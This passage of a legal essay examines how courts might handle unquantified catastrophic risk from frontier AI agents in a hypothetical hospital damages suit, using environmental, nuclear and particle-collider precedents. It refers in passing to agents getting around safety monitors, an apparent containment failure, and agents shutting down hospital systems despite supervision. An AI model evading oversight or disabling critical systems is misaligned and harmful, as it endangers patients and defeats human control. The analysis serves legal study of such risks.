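The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) described a different approach, which environmentalists had proposed for cases about serious public health hazards. Once the plaintiffs had produced enough evidence to win if nobody answered it, the defendant would have to prove that its activity was safe. Supporters reasoned that the heavier burden should fall on whoever has the best access to the information. AI developers fit that description rather well, since they hold the logs and can run tests on models that outsiders never see.

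The proposal would change the usual burden of proof, and the Supreme Court plurality in the benzene case later refused to make industry prove that a safe level existed. A trial judge could take a smaller step and give little weight to the developer's complaint that the families have no figure, if the developer could have measured how often its monitors failed and chose not to. The families would still need evidence that the monitors do fail.

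### A risk of unknown size

Judges have been more willing to act on unquantified risks when enforcing environmental statutes. The best example is *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), which the *Ethyl* court relied on. Reserve Mining discharged about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior from its iron ore plant in Silver Bay, Minnesota. The waste contained fibers very similar to asbestos, and Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake. The federal government and three states sued. After a trial with more than 100 witnesses, the trial judge ordered the plant to stop its discharges immediately.

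Doctors knew that asbestos could kill. Cancer had killed three to four times the expected number of workers in the groups that one of the government's experts had studied. But those workers had inhaled large amounts, and nobody knew whether swallowing a much smaller amount was dangerous. Scientists also couldn't reliably count the fibers in the water. When they examined tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, they found virtually no fibers from the plant.

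Dr. Arnold Brown, the main court-appointed expert, testified that he couldn't predict any cancers from this evidence. He also said that, as a physician, he thought the fibers should not be in people's drinking water. He saw no contradiction, because scientists require a high level of proof before accepting a cause, while a doctor has to decide what is safest for patients without waiting for that proof.

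The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighboring states, accepted that nobody had proved any past injury and that future harm was not more likely than not. It still found "a reasonable medical concern for the public health" and held that the discharges had to end. But it gave the company a reasonable time to switch to disposing of its waste on land, because the danger was not imminent.

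A plaintiff can cite this decision to show that a court can recognize a risk nobody can measure, but not to show that such a risk is highly significant. The judges found only that the fibers created some risk, which was enough because the water pollution statute covered discharges "endangering" public health, a word they read as precautionary. For the air around the plant, they relied on violations of Minnesota's pollution rules and rejected the federal common law of nuisance as a basis for relief. They also thought it unwise to rely on nuisance law for the water.

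A plaintiff also should not present *Reserve Mining* and *Ethyl* as two independent authorities. In *Reserve Mining*, the Eighth Circuit took much of its reasoning from Judge Skelly Wright's dissent in an earlier round of *Ethyl*. When the full D.C. Circuit reheard *Ethyl*, it adopted Wright's view and cited *Reserve Mining* in support.

### The risk that a regulator would not study

*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) arose from a plan to store used nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a citizens' group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider terrorism before it licensed the storage facility. The NRC refused, giving as one reason that nobody could quantify the chance of an attack.

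The Ninth Circuit held that being unable to give a probability for a terrorist attack did not excuse the NRC from studying the risk under NEPA. The NRC could study how terrorists might attack, which parts of the site were vulnerable and what might escape without knowing how likely an attack was. In its own 1983 policy statement, it had accepted qualitative judgments by experts where data were scarce. The judges also questioned how terrorism could be too remote to study when the NRC was conducting a thorough security review because of it.

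Plaintiffs will want to use that last point against AI developers. Several companies employ teams to prevent catastrophes, and OpenAI halted its most advanced training for more than a week after a containment failure. If such a company's lawyers told a court that catastrophic risk was science fiction, a judge could reasonably ask why the company employs those teams. Such measures are good evidence against a claim that the danger is imaginary, but poor evidence of how large it is, because people sensibly take precautions against things that will probably never happen.

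The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, was less receptive when New Jersey asked for a similar study of an airborne attack on the Oyster Creek nuclear plant. It held that the effects of an attack were too speculative and remote for relicensing the plant to count as their cause. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) calls that part of the decision "troubling". An AI developer could use the court's reasoning if a terrorist used its model, but not in the hospital case.

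Even in the Ninth Circuit, the citizens' group won only a further study. The NRC produced the study, and the court rejected the group's challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), a case about a Navy site in downtown San Diego, the same court held that the Navy had to address a possible terrorist attack and had done so adequately.

### How much of this applies to damages

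NEPA requires an agency to investigate a serious danger, and an agency that fails to do so breaks the law even if the danger turns out to be small. In a damages suit, the hospital families have to investigate the danger themselves, and they lose unless they prove a highly significant risk. It isn't enough for everyone to agree that somebody ought to look into it.

Judges in regulatory cases can also adjust the remedy to suit weak evidence. In *Reserve Mining*, the evidence was too weak to justify closing the plant at once but strong enough to justify a timetable. A judge in a damages suit can't respond to suggestive evidence that an activity is abnormally dangerous by awarding half the damages. If the judge classifies frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, the developer pays for all the harm that the rule covers, and if not, the families get nothing on this claim.

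In both cases the judges refused to treat a missing number as proof that the risk was negligible. This reasoning about evidence carries over because it doesn't depend on the wording of any statute. If the families' experts can explain how an agent could disable a hospital, what is supposed to prevent it, and how those safeguards have failed, the developer shouldn't get summary judgment just because no expert will put a percentage on the risk. But the judge still has to decide whether the evidence shows a high enough risk, and neither case helps much with that.

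### Judging the assessment instead of the science

Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considers what a judge should have done if the collider suit had reached the scientific dispute. A judge can't settle whether tiny black holes would evaporate, but can examine how people concluded that the collider was safe. Johnson would have courts look at the theory behind a risk assessment, the quality of the work, and the assessors' biases and conflicts of interest. These questions don't require a probability, and courts routinely ask similar ones about witnesses.

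Johnson noticed that the theoretical case for the collider's safety was partly circular. One of the arguments relied on Hawking radiation, the process that is supposed to make black holes evaporate. No experiment had confirmed it, and one way to confirm it was to run the collider. AI developers have a similar problem, because the surest way to find out whether a new model can get around its monitors is to train it. They can reduce the problem by testing smaller models first and pausing during training to check. The judge in the hospital case should therefore ask how well tests on earlier models predicted what later ones did. If the developer's last three predictions were wrong, the judge should put little trust in the fourth, even without understanding the technical details.

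In 2007 one of the collider's magnet units blew up during a test because of a design error that four engineering reviews had missed. The director of the American laboratory that built the magnet said his staff were "dumbfounded" to have overlooked such a simple balance of forces. The error had nothing to do with black holes, but it shows that able people can check something repeatedly and still get it wrong. A developer may tell the court that four teams approved its safety case. The families' lawyer should ask whether any of them measured how long the monitors took to stop an agent. If all four accepted the figure of one minute without measuring it, their approvals together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

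To test for bias, a judge could ask whether the assessment might have come out differently. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the safety reports, told a magazine in 2010 that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion". He reasonably thought that the same argument from cosmic rays (natural particles that strike the Earth) answered each new worry. But a review is weak evidence for its result if nothing could have changed that result.

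By this measure, a developer looks more credible if its safety process has sometimes produced unwelcome answers. Anthropic's decision to raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low" would count in its favor, as would OpenAI's pause. The same facts help plaintiffs prove that the risk exists, so a developer's lawyer must decide how much to emphasize them.

Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid in particle physics. All five members of CERN's safety group came from its theory division. The main supporting paper had an author who worked elsewhere but was expecting a visiting position at CERN. By CERN's account, half the world's particle physicists go there for their research, so there were few knowledgeable outsiders to ask. Courts dealing with AI have more experts to choose from, because universities, government institutes and rival companies all employ people who could judge a safety assessment.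 But they often depend on the developer for access to the model. A judge should find out who chose the outside evaluators, whether they could publish without permission, and whether they would have lost access if their report had been critical.

The families' computer scientist should have to answer similar questions. The developer's lawyer can ask whether her opinion depends on how agents behave now or on a theory about how they will behave in ten years. She may have searched the logs only for cases in which the safeguards failed. If no evidence has ever made her less worried, her conclusion may have been as fixed in advance as any at CERN. The lawyer should also ask whether she advises a rival company or works for a group that raises money by warning about AI. None of this would disqualify her, since most experts on AI risk have some stake in the subject, just as most particle physicists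 had some connection with CERN. But her evidence carries more weight if someone with different interests has checked it.

Johnson had in mind plaintiffs who want a court to stop an experiment, where a badly flawed safety assessment may be reason enough to wait for a better one. In a damages suit, the hospital families still have to prove the size of the risk, so they should lose if they show only that the developer's assessment is flawed.

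The families could offer a comparison instead of a probability. They could show that agents at several hospitals have shut down important systems despite careful supervision, and that staff restored them with only minutes to spare. They could also produce accident figures for trucks that haul gasoline, in a state whose courts have already classed that work as abnormally dangerous. A judge might not be able to say whether the chance of a disaster is 2 percent or 20, but could still be persuaded that running these agents in hospitals is at least as dangerous as hauling gasoline. The developer will object that this is still an estimate. To some extent it is, but the families would only have to defend a lower limit, and the judge could check it against an activity with known accident figures.
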